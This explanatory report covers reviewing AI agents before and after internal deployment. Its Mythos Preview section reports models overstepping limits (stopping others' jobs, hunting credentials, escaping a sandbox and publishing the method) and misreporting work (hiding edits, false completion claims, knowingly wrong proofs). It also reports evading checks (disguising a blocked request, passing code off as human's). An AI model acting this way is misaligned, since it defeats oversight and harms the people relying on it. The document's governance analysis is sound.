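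- *Information.* Customers, journalists and researchers notice problems in a public model. Regulators usually learn about an internal one only if the developer tells them.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be unusually capable, and worried that it might damage the company's systems. Anthropic therefore added a 24-hour review before wide internal use, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Previously, staff could start using a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready.

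For those 24 hours, Anthropic limited the model to a small testing group and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included the following:

| Assessment | What the specialists wanted to know |
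|---|---|
| Scenarios run by an automated auditor | Does the model behave badly, including when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested? |
| Tests of evading safeguards | Can it get around monitoring and restrictions? |
| Checks for sandbagging | Does it deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities? |
| Tests of unwritten reasoning | How much can it work out without writing down steps that people can read? |
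| A week of real prompts from staff's coding agents | How would it have handled ordinary work? |
| Recent training records | Has it already behaved badly in training? |
| Attacks by security specialists | Will it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys? |

The team found no evidence of "coherent misaligned goals". The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block.

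The team also found reasons for caution. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult math problems.

This was a prior review because it finished before wide use began and the research leaders could have refused to allow that use. Unlike the retailer, Anthropic supplies its own model, so it could replay a week of real work without giving the data to another company.

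Anthropic describes the review as a "coarse go/no-go check". The leaders could also have considered a partial approval, like the one the retailer's reviewers could give. For example, they could have let staff use the model for coding but required a person to confirm each command until monitoring provided more evidence. The warning about hidden side tasks would have been a good reason to do so.

### What the review missed

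Anthropic saw the most concerning behavior only after staff began using the model more widely. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. These are some examples of what those versions did:

- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job. It stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.
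- While preparing some code-related material for an employee, it posted the material on a public web page, which the employee had not wanted.
- It searched the memory of running programs for credentials, and in several cases reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.
- After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, it kept the edits out of the record of changes.

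In the best-known incident, which happened during a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher received an unexpected email. The model then published details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. But they were more capable, so their rare failures could do more damage, and staff gave them more freedom because they were usually reliable. A developer that reviews only how often a model misbehaves will miss both effects.

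The company acknowledges that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally. It gives several reasons why the 24-hour review did not reveal it:

- The automated auditor struggled to imitate the very long sessions in which the worst behavior occurred.
- Much of that behavior was rare. Monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, too few for a short test to detect reliably.
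- A small testing group could not reproduce the variety of work the model would meet across the company.
- The short deadline led the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

More time would help with the deadline and with rare behavior, but it would not solve the problem of variety, because adding testers and tasks gradually turns the test into the deployment it is supposed to precede. As the retailer would, a developer can give the model to more people in stages and monitor it closely at each one. Controls that work during use also matter. In one incident, Claude Code's automated check stopped the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, and the check stopped it a second time.

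A model can also misbehave during training, before staff use it. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records from training and found that a model had gotten around network restrictions and downloaded data from the internet that let it take a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A review before internal deployment comes too late to prevent such behavior, so the training environment needs its own safeguards.

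### Whether the practice continued

Anthropic concluded that the review was worth having and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools staff use. It is unclear whether the company has kept that promise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has sections on pilot use and monitoring, but its table of contents has no counterpart to April's section on assessing the model before internal deployment. This is only weak evidence that the company stopped, because it could have repeated the review without giving it a heading.

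The June card shows that problems in internal use continued. In one of its examples of the model's shortcomings, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Such behavior could defeat a rule like the one Amazon reportedly considered, which required extra approval only for AI-assisted changes.

Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This is good evidence that the company monitors its models after deployment, but it does not establish that a review took place beforehand.

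### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a voluntary limit on its internal use of new models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment. It also proposes principles for AI legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems.

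Unlike a review, the 14-day wait ends regardless of what anyone has found, and staff can use the model for work other than capabilities research in the meantime. The company also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. For example, using the model to fix a fault in software that trains other models could be routine maintenance or a contribution to the next model.

The wait could still improve a review by giving reviewers more time. If staff spend two weeks using the model for less sensitive work, reviewers can examine what the monitoring finds before anyone connects the model to capabilities research. This would work like an early stage of the retailer's rollout, provided someone could extend the wait if the results were bad. Such a wait might also have revealed some of the behavior that the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed.

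The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself. Six such waits would total only 12 weeks. He objects to the speed of AI development, and 14 days does very little to slow it, but it gives reviewers considerably more time than the 24 hours they had before.

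Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The delay gives the company more time to prepare, but doesn't determine what a review must cover once the model exists. Another of Amodei's measures, working with embedded evaluators, could do more to close the information gap. Anthropic has begun working with these outsiders, who have access similar to an employee's and so could see how the company uses a model before release.

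### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It asked the companies what testing they required before "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams could use the model for normal work, and whether outside safety tests came before or after that point. It had asked the same questions in 2025.

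| | 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: when outside tests finished | Apparently after broad internal deployment | After broad internal deployment |
| Other companies: when outside tests finished | One before; one partly before | One before |
| OpenAI: testing required for broad internal deployment | No specific level; extra safeguards for models with "Critical" capability, which it did not yet have | No specific level; more work on evaluations and safeguards as models reach "High" cybersecurity capability |
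| Other companies: testing required | One had no formal requirements; one required the same effort as for external release | One had formal requirements, less strict than for external release |

"Partly before" means the company had finished outside tests of hacking ability, scheming, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it).

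The question OpenAI answered about timing covered only tests by outsiders, so the company may have tested its models itself before deploying them. Outside tests done before public release can still come too late for internal use. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

OpenAI's answers on requirements changed. In 2025, it referred to safeguards for a level of capability that none of its models had reached. By 2026, it considered internal deployment a risk at the lower "High" level, because a model good at hacking might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It described a system in which one of its most capable models reads the full record of internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning, and raises an alert if an agent may have departed from the user's intent or broken company policy. This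 system monitors agents during use, and in its answer OpenAI did not commit to any particular test beforehand.

A trend among the other companies is harder to identify. One company reported having no formal requirements for internal deployment in 2025, and none did in 2026, but the respondents changed and some skipped questions. The 2025 results covered OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026, Meta replied, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not, so the survey has no answers from four of the nine companies in the index.

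The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The retailer could let its chief operating officer settle such a dispute because the worst likely outcome was a limited loss of money. Executives at a frontier developer may be weighing a lead over competitors against harm to people outside the company.

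### SB 53, RAISE and the EU code of practice

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, in almost identical wording. The news site The Paypers reports that RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act is less clear about internal use, but a code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

| Rule | What it asks of developers on internal use | Does review have to come first? |
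|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on internal risks about every three months | Partly. The plan must cover a check of safeguards when deciding on extensive internal use, but the developer designs the check |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect against insiders and against sabotage by models, and describe how the company uses the model | Unclear for a model that the company uses only internally |

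The US laws require a developer to explain how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards as part of the decision to use a model "extensively internally". This is the closest they come to requiring prior review. But Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively" or provides for independent verification. A developer could give a model to a few research teams and reasonably argue that the requirement did not yet apply.

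Delaney and colleagues observe that the laws also set no minimum standard for the plan. If Anthropic wrote its 24-hour review into its plan, it would have to carry out that review, but another developer could promise only an hour of automated tests and still comply. No regulator has to approve either decision, and the quarterly report may arrive weeks after staff start using the model.

Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, unless the systems' sole purpose is scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the code refers only indirectly to internal deployment for AI research, whereas SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. The strongest indication is the code's definition of "use", which includes use by the developer. The code also requires developers to assess the ability to automate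 AI research as a source of risk.

The main weakness of the EU code is timing. Developers must give the European AI Office a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. Kwon and Casper explain that for a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a general safety framework. Developers could still have to assess risk earlier, but the regulator might not see the assessment until the model was about to go on the market. The code binds only the companies that have signed it, although others must still show that they comply with the Act.

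### A common standard for reporting

Because the laws leave so much to the developer, Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard for reports that would satisfy all three. They ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It should cover two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses one. For each, the developer considers three things:

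- *Means.* Could the model or employee cause serious harm and conceal it? Arguments that a model is incapable of this will weaken as models improve.
- *Motive.* Is the model or employee inclined to do so? This is difficult to measure in a model, because it may behave well only when it detects a test.
- *Opportunity.* Would access controls and monitoring let it happen? The developer should have people attack these controls regularly, since they can fail in unexpected ways.

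The 24-hour review produced evidence about Mythos Preview's means, motive and opportunity. The tests of hidden side tasks concerned means, and the attempts to persuade the model to steal weights concerned motive. The tests of evading safeguards concerned both means and opportunity, because they help show whether monitoring would catch the model. The later incidents most clearly weakened the case that the model lacked opportunity, since it reached credentials that Anthropic had meant to keep from it.

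To decide when to report, the developer works through three questions:

1. Is the system riskier than any that the company has already released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, the developer needs to do nothing beyond its routine reporting.
2. Has the risk risen since the last safety case, or is there no safety case yet? If so, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days. A serious and unforeseen incident also calls for one.
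3. If the existing safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, a short report may be enough.

The standard is more lenient about small changes than the retailer should be. Adding one tool or editing the instructions does not by itself require a new safety case. That is reasonable for a company that changes its internal systems every day, but one tool turned the retailer's harmless ticket reader into an agent that pays out money. Delaney and colleagues rely on the quarterly report to catch small changes that add up, so a dangerous combination could run for up to three months before the developer reports it.

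Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a safety case, an argument that the model is safe, whenever they deploy a substantially riskier model internally. The 14-day deadline lets developers send this to the regulator after staff have started using the model. A developer could still finish the safety case before deployment and use the 14 days only to prepare the report. The standard also asks developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, which would be most useful while someone could still act on them.

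### Did Anthropic publish its Mythos assessment on time?

Anthropic has its own reporting rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and whether it has met them can depend on when a deadline starts. Its staff started using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company published its discussion of the model's risks 42 days later, on April 7. The online forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under one of the policy's rules and possibly too late under another.

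The stronger complaint is about outside access. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Anthropic treated the April announcement as the public deployment, but some partners, including several of the world's largest technology companies, had already been using the model for several weeks. The policy does not define public deployment, so Anthropic could reply that early access for a small group of partners does not count. The author finds that unconvincing because the April release was also limited to selected organizations.

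The complaint about internal use is less certain. Anthropic must publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether a very low risk can be significantly higher is open to interpretation. The author was not persuaded by Claude Opus 4.6's answer that there was a strong case that Anthropic should have applied the rule.

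The more serious problem is that the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that a model qualifies, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. Publishing on April 7 was on time if Anthropic decided in mid-March, and no deadline applied if it never decided. A company can therefore comply while its staff use a model for months, as long as nobody formally concludes that the model is riskier.

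The author thinks the delay itself mattered little, and worries more about whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. The author proposes requiring Anthropic to determine whether a model falls under the rule before deploying it internally. Anthropic could have recorded that decision during the 24-hour review, when specialists had just tested the model and research leaders were about to decide whether to allow wider use. The 30 days could then have run from February 24, a date that outsiders can check.

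## Finding and regularizing agents already in use

Anthropic knew which day its staff started using Mythos Preview. Most organizations don't know when an agent was first used, because they learn about it later, if at all. They can no longer review the agent before it is used, but they can still change it after a review, or shut it down if they can manage without it.

### Building an inventory

The search can start with records the organization already has. Low-code platforms list the agents on them, and the teams that run the model gateway and issue credentials keep their own lists. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which combines such records, and uses it for its own agents. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), the product automatically collects each agent's owner, intended users and lifecycle stage from the platforms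 it supports. The technology news site IT Brief reports that a preview version can also import agent lists from Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

Microsoft had more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents in April, according to Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026) in *How Microsoft Does IT*. Reviewing each one by hand is impractical, so administrators look for agents that have no owner, no users or a duplicate, and use automated rules to rank the rest by permissions, connectors and use. A product manager told Redmond Channel Partner that the hardest part, more than the technology, was "building the weekly rhythm" in which IT, security and business teams look at the same facts and act on them.

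Platform records omit some of the most useful facts about agents. DataRobot's *Shadow agents*, a guide from an AI software vendor, suggests asking which prototypes have become part of recurring work, which agents use shared credentials and which keep no logs. The refund agent might fit all three descriptions, and if it is a script on an employee's laptop, it might not be on any list either.

### Why a script is hard to recognize

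A security team that searched laptops for programs that behave like agents would also find a lot of ordinary software. A typical agent keeps a connection open to an outside service and runs commands between messages, but so does a tool that downloads and installs code packages. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI.

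They describe what an observer can see of a program *p* as a pair:

*x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))*

A detector can use a program's behavior, such as the other programs it starts and the timing of its connections, or its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. If an agent and an ordinary script behave the same way, a detector that uses only behavior will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the script. To tell them apart, it has to know which service each one contacts.

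A program that contacts a model is not necessarily an agent, since a simple chat program does this too but takes no actions. Canale and Soulis therefore built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows that looks for programs that both connect to a known model service and run commands. Its catalog of these services has 184 entries. It also checks installed software, settings and Windows' own record of recently used programs, but it does not read prompts or the contents of files.

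The argument applies only to exact twins. Finer patterns, such as the delay between a model's answer and the next command, may reveal real agents. Canale and Soulis did not test a detector that uses these patterns.

### How well the detector worked

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 ordinary programs five times each on a single laptop. The agents contacted real services, mostly model providers, but never received a model's answer. The ordinary programs included three behavioral twins and five common developer tasks. For comparison, Canale and Soulis also tried a list of known program names and two behavior-based rules. The table counts a program as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs.

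| Method | Agents caught, out of 12 | Ordinary programs wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. This result supports the argument about twins, although Canale and Soulis built the twins to make that point.

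Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It caught two of the agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it caught 11 of the 12. Earlier versions had failed on five of the 21 programs, and Canale and Soulis fixed the detector before running the final test on the same programs. The test also included only nine ordinary programs, so a detector that wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary software would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Agent Detector reported only AI tools among the roughly 350 processes normally running on the laptop, which is somewhat reassuring, but that was one developer's machine.

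In separate tests, it missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. It also cannot detect agents that run entirely in the cloud, which is one reason to search platform records as well.

Agent Detector can also fail to identify an agent's model provider because it scans only once an hour. Many providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector relies on the laptop's temporary record of the domain names it has looked up. In the tests, these entries lasted five minutes at most. If an agent keeps one connection open all day, the provider's entry will usually have expired before the next scan.

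Scans are more likely to find an agent if it contacts a provider that has its own reserved addresses. Agent Detector found one such agent, which connected intermittently, in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. If the agent worked for eight hours and each hourly scan had the same independent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one scan would find it would be about 98% (1 − 0.625⁸). An agent that works for a few minutes each night could go undetected for months.

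### Telling employees about the search

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it doesn't block it but shows the employee a notice with the company's AI policy, which the employee has to acknowledge. The notice returns at every scan until the agent is gone. Like Haag and Eckhardt, Canale and Soulis expect early blocking to lead employees to hide their use, so they chose to inform builders instead. Microsoft's comparable search for agents on laptops does not notify users.

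A company in Europe may be barred from searching for agents in secret. French law requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring tool before it collects information about them, and companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council. Under EU data protection law, the employer also needs a legal basis for the search. Clicking on the notice doesn't count as consent, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Canale and Soulis add that hourly findings create a record of when each person works with an agent, so the company should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

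### A model of unchecked growth

Agents can create scripts, scheduled jobs, connectors and even other agents. Canale and Soulis call these products artifacts and model how the unapproved ones build up. Once every employee uses an unapproved agent, the number of artifacts per employee, *x*, changes each month as follows:

*next month's x = (1 − δ + σφ)x + ρ*

- *δ* is the share of artifacts that disappear each month because the organization retires them or people abandon them.
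- *φ* is the share of artifacts that are themselves agents.
- *σ* is the number of new artifacts that each of those agents creates per month without a person's involvement.
- *ρ* is the number of artifacts that each employee creates per month with an agent's help.

The product *σφ* is the rate at which artifacts reproduce. For example, if one artifact in five is an agent and each agent creates a new artifact every two months, *σφ* is 0.10 per month.

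The number of artifacts is stable when losses equal additions, so *δx = σφx + ρ*, which gives

*x = ρ / (δ − σφ)*

In Canale and Soulis's illustration, each employee creates 0.5 artifacts a month (*ρ*), and agents create 0.10 a month for each existing artifact (*σφ*). If the organization retires 15% of artifacts a month, the number settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 per employee. At that level, it retires 1.5 artifacts per employee each month, which equals the 1.0 that agents create plus the 0.5 that employees create. If it retires only 5%, the existing stock grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months, even without employees' own additions.

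| Retired each month | Where the number of artifacts settles |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nowhere: the stock grows 5% a month, plus employees' additions |
| 10% | Nowhere: it grows by 0.5 per employee a month |
| 12% | 25 per employee |
| 15% | 10 per employee |
| 20% | 5 per employee |

All these values are illustrative. Canale and Soulis do not know the real values for any organization and have found no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which agents create more artifacts by themselves. If *σ* is close to zero, the explosive case never arises. The model also sets no upper limit on the number of artifacts, whereas a real company would run out of computing budget or useful tasks. An artifact can be a harmless script, so ten per employee is a poor measure of the possible damage.

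The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Retirement has to keep pace with the whole stock of artifacts, including those the company cannot find. If a company could find only a third of its artifacts and people abandoned none, it would have to retire 45% of the visible ones each month to reach 15% overall. Preventing agents from creating scheduled jobs or other agents lowers *σ* directly. It also works on agents the company has not found, if the restriction applies to the systems they use. The restriction matters for approved agents too, because they can still create artifacts that nobody has reviewed.

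### A procedure for retroactive review

Suppose the retailer discovers the refund agent six months after it started paying customers. The review could have four steps:

1. *Find the owner.* DataRobot recommends a business owner, who answers for the agent's purpose and risks, and a technical owner, who maintains it. Microsoft's general policy also calls for two owners, at least one of them an employee, as Powers and colleagues explain. If nobody claims the agent, the retailer can disable it and see who complains.
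2. *Limit its access.* The security team saves the logs, replaces any borrowed login and either removes the refund tool or has a supervisor approve each payment. If an agent could do serious harm, this step should come before the search for an owner.
3. *Judge the risk.* The owner completes the same review file as for a new agent. The reviewers also look at what the agent has already done, including whom it paid and which customers' details it sent to the model's supplier.
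4. *Retire, replace or adopt it.* Adoption means that the agent gets its own identity, approved limits and a place in the inventory. Replacement suits an agent that does a useful job badly. If it does nothing the retailer needs, the retailer retires it and cancels its credentials.

The third step's one advantage over a prior review is real evidence. In six months at 1,500 refunds a month, the agent has paid 9,000 refunds. If someone checks a random sample of 300 and finds no serious mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes over that period was probably below 1%, which no test with invented tickets can show. But a clean record does not justify broad permissions the agent never needed.

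Deadlines keep the agent from running indefinitely while its owner puts off the paperwork. Microsoft offers a tool for this called Compliance Hub, which checks agents built in Copilot Studio every day and opens a case if one breaks a rule the company has set. The maker then has to explain the agent's purpose, the sensitivity of its data and the expected number of users. Microsoft's *Set up and configure Copilot Studio Kit Compliance Hub* lists these default deadlines:

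| Risk | Deadline | If the maker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 days | The tool deletes the agent |
| Medium | 5 days | The tool quarantines the agent |
| Low | 10 days | An administrator decides what to do |

Microsoft's *Define and enforce agent compliance with Copilot Studio Kit Compliance Hub* explains that users cannot run a quarantined agent but its owner can still fix it, while deletion is permanent. Quarantine is the better first response even for high-risk agents, because it stops the harm just as quickly and an owner who is away at the time can still repair the agent later.

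Microsoft lists publishing an agent to production without review as an example of a low-risk violation. The maker has to supply a justification and the general information on the form. The low rating makes sense if other rules catch dangerous agents, since an administrator can't tell from a missing review how much harm an agent can do. But a company that relied on this rule alone would treat a refund agent and a meeting summarizer alike, and neither would stop automatically when the deadline passed.

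### Why it is hard to refuse a running agent

Once people depend on an agent, refusing it disrupts their work. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow IT systems, based on interviews with people who had built, used or managed such systems at German and Swiss organizations. After identifying the systems, the organizations phased out four, replaced 11, transferred four to the IT department and left eight with the business units that had built them.

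Widely used systems were much more likely to survive. The organizations kept six of the eight large systems but only six of the 19 small ones. They may have kept the large systems because they depended on them, but quality also mattered. The dropped systems generally had both technical faults and problems with people, such as reliance on a single developer, while most of the survivors had neither. The sample is small, and the interviewees chose cases they considered especially revealing.

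*A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* (Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden, 2017) found that three companies were similarly willing to keep existing shadow IT. In 62% of cases, they chose to re-engineer it or move some of the work on it to the IT department. Both studies concern older software, but they suggest that a company should prepare to repair and adopt many of the agents it finds.

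As with a pilot, the retailer may have given support staff other work while the refund agent was running. If staff needed four minutes per ticket, the agent's 3,000 tickets a month would take them 200 hours, more than one full-time job. A reviewer who switches off the agent has to find people to do that work, and the head of support will press for approval whatever the reviewer concludes.

A less drastic option is to reduce the agent's access so that it goes back to proposing refunds for a supervisor to approve. At two minutes for each of 1,500 refunds, this would take 50 hours a month instead of 200. Customers would still get their money, and the extra work would give the head of support a reason to finish the review file quickly. The agent's login should also expire after perhaps 30 days, as it would in a pilot, and the retailer should use that time to arrange cover for the tickets. The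 reviewers can then ask whether they would approve the agent if it were not already running.

It is easier still to catch an agent before many people depend on it. An older Microsoft toolkit for low-code apps emails makers who have shared an app with more than 20 users or with a group but have given no business justification for it. Microsoft's IT department also lets team-owned agents continue only with regular confirmation that someone is still accountable for them. However, at one of the four risk levels that Powers and colleagues describe, Microsoft's internal rules let makers publish an agent while its review is still under way. A slow review then gives users more time to come to depend on an agent that the reviewers may refuse.

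### Amnesties

Some organizations offer amnesties that let employees report their unapproved AI tools without being punished. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* supports this approach by citing a Software AG survey of 6,000 knowledge workers, in which 46% said they would keep using unauthorized tools even if their employer banned them. The consultancy EPC Group recommends a 30-day amnesty that the chief executive or finance chief announces in writing. Neither source compares how many agents employees disclosed with and without an amnesty.

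An amnesty could reveal agents that no scan can find, such as a script that runs for five seconds at night. But freedom from punishment may not be enough to persuade a builder to report an agent. In the earlier example, the agent would save its builder 120 hours over a year, the forms took 8 hours, and reviewers refused one agent in four. The builder would therefore expect to lose 38 hours by reporting the agent, but only 24 by staying silent, given a 20% chance that the company finds the agent and shuts it down.

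The company can change that result in two ways. If reviewers repair most agents and refuse only one in ten, the expected loss from reporting is 20 hours. If better searches raise the chance of discovery to 40%, the expected loss from staying silent is 48 hours. An amnesty should therefore include a credible offer to keep useful agents and be followed by a thorough search.

The main danger of an amnesty is that builders learn to expect approval after use. If the retailer held one every January, an employee could launch an agent in November, skip the two-month wait and report it without penalty. Colleagues who had waited for permission would feel foolish. The retailer can reduce this risk by holding only one amnesty and limiting it to agents that were already running when it was announced. Builders would avoid punishment for skipping approval, but their agents would lose risky powers until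 the reviewers had finished.

The retailer also has to prepare to review the agents that employees disclose. Its reviewer can take only two extra agents in a normal month, so 60 disclosed agents would take 30 months. Automated checks can handle the simple ones, but the retailer may need extra reviewers for the rest. If it uses review time from the normal queue instead, employees who ask before launching an agent will wait longer because of colleagues who launched theirs without asking.

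## Rules and incentives that put review before use, and how to audit them

Banks, Meta and US federal agencies have worked under rules that call for review before use. Regulators wrote many of these rules for statistical models or consumer products, but the rules still help explain what lets a reviewer delay a launch.

### Bank model validation

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on checking these models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017.

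The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model if they work separately from its developers and the bank's pay practices support such challenge. Their influence comes from formal authority, their standing in the bank and the backing of senior managers. Someone must also have the authority to restrict a model's use.

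The FDIC also explains why banks shouldn't rely on a model's users to find its faults. Users focus on what affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. For example, if the retailer judges its head of support by how little the department pays out, a refund agent that wrongly rejects claims will look like a success. Someone outside the department has to check the rejected claims.

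The 2011 guidance for banks never fit agents well. It defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and an agent that reads a complaint and pays a refund may not produce any. According to a footnote, banks should also rigorously control methods that fall outside this definition.

### How the 2026 revision treats agents

On April 17, 2026, the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose its own controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the same day, announced plans to request information on how banks use AI, including agents.

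Under the new guidance, banks should in most cases validate the models it still covers before first using them. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation, with limits or closer monitoring, and the bank decides what is urgent. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Reviewers still need independence and influence, but the definition of effective challenge no longer includes pay.

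In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that does cover agents. Citing a recent executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what regulators previously called AI. The framework suggests judging an agent by what could happen if it fails, not by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

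The OCC's framework describes what a bank "may" do before deploying an agent, such as documenting the agent's purpose, its data and the actions it can take. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that none of this is enforceable.

Examiners can still put pressure on banks by asking questions. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks. By October, regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six unnamed people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand,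 Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

But other recent policies make it harder for examiners to formally criticize a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to withdraw those policies. A bank employee who wants to delay an agent can therefore warn that an examiner may ask about it, but cannot cite the model guidance as a reason to validate the agent first.

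### Meta's privacy review

A 2020 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives Meta's privacy reviewers firmer legal support. It requires Meta to assess the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product, service or practice that collects or uses consumer data, and to put safeguards in place. The order came out of a settlement in which the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion. An independent assessor examines the privacy program. The chief executive must certify compliance and can face personal penalties for certifying falsely.

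A reviewer at Meta can therefore warn a product team that launching without an assessment might violate the order. The order covers practices as well as products, so it might also apply to an internal agent that uses customers' data. The FTC can also revisit the order, and it later sought changes that Meta called an attempt to "dramatically rewrite" it.

People used to carry out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to heise online's *Internal documents*, Meta announced the change internally in March 2025 and began introducing it in April and May.

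Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team must verify that it has met them before launch. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

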